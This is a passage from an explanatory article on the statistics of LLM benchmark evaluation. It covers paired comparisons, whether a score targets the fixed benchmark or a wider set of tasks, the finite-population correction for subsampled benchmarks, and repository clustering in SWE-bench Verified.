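Repeating each question helps more when testers compare two models on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation between attempts at the same question then usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Pairing the results by question cancels much of the effect of question difficulty, but not the randomness in the models' answers. For two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference is 11 points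 without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many attempts.

### The benchmark itself or a wider set of tasks

So far, the variation between questions has counted as a source of error, but whether it should depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report* names two possible targets. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is accuracy on the wider set of similar questions.

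If the goal is to measure accuracy on the benchmark itself and the model answers every question, the choice of questions causes no sampling error, because anyone who repeated the test would use the same ones. The only sampling error comes from randomness in the model's answers. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores exactly 50% every time, but the binomial formula still gives a standard error above zero.

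The LeetCode results show how much the target matters. For a model that solves 50% of the problems, with a ρ of 0.744 and five attempts at each of the 99 problems, the formulas give three different standard errors:

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 99 problems | 1.1 points |
| All 495 attempts treated as independent | 2.2 points |
| Accuracy on similar problems in general | 4.5 points |

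Treating the attempts as independent makes the interval too wide for the fixed benchmark and too narrow for new problems, by a factor of about two in each case in Zhou and colleagues' data. To calculate the correct interval for the fixed benchmark, a tester needs at least two attempts per problem, because a single attempt does not show how much a model's answers vary.

Testers often run only part of a benchmark to save money, which puts them between the two cases. Suppose they draw n questions at random from a benchmark of N, and the recorded result for each question is fixed. The variance around the full benchmark's score is approximately

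(1 − n/N) · σ²/n

The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction. It is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the benchmark, and falls to 0 when the sample includes every question. If the benchmark is itself a random sample of N questions from a wider set, its score differs from the wider set's by chance, with variance σ²/N. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) separates the uncertainty into these same two parts. Adding them gives the ordinary formula again:

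(1 − n/N) · σ²/n + σ²/N = σ²/n

The ordinary standard error is therefore right for the wider set, and the corrected one for the benchmark. For a system that solves half of a 500-task benchmark, with independent tasks, they compare as follows:

| Tasks tested | For the 500 tasks | For the wider set |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 250 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 450 | 0.7 points | 2.4 points |
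| 500 | 0 | 2.2 points |

The correction also applies to sources, which is why Qiu's detailed formula predicted better than the simple one. Those experiments estimated the score on the whole pool. The maths tests with 100 templates used a large share of the available templates, so their scores varied less than the simple formula assumes, and the ordinary interval contained the whole-pool score 99% of the time. In the software tests, only 10 repositories had at least five tasks, so choosing eight of them multiplied the variance between repositories by 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. Leaving out the correction made the software predictions 25% to 35% too high.

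Ye recommends treating the fixed benchmark as the target when reporting results on a published test or comparing two models on the same problems. Wang argues that testers rarely care about the particular questions, with exceptions such as a driving test whose questions are public, or important unsolved problems. For text classifiers, Anglin bases the choice on whether researchers will use the classifier on people outside the collection they sampled from. If they won't, the classifier should also learn habits of speech peculiar to the people in the collection.

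When a developer uses a benchmark score to predict how well a model will do on other work, the number of sources matters even if the model has answered every question in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has an average of about 42 tasks per repository. With a ρ of 0.034, its 500 tasks provide about as much evidence about tasks from other repositories as 210 independent tasks would, and probably less because the repositories differ in size.

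That calculation treats the 12 repositories as a random sample of software projects, which they are not. Zhou and colleagues raise the same concern about their own test, which used the newest LeetCode problems instead of a random selection. The wider interval is still the better guide to performance on new tasks, but it does not include any error from choosing unrepresentative sources.
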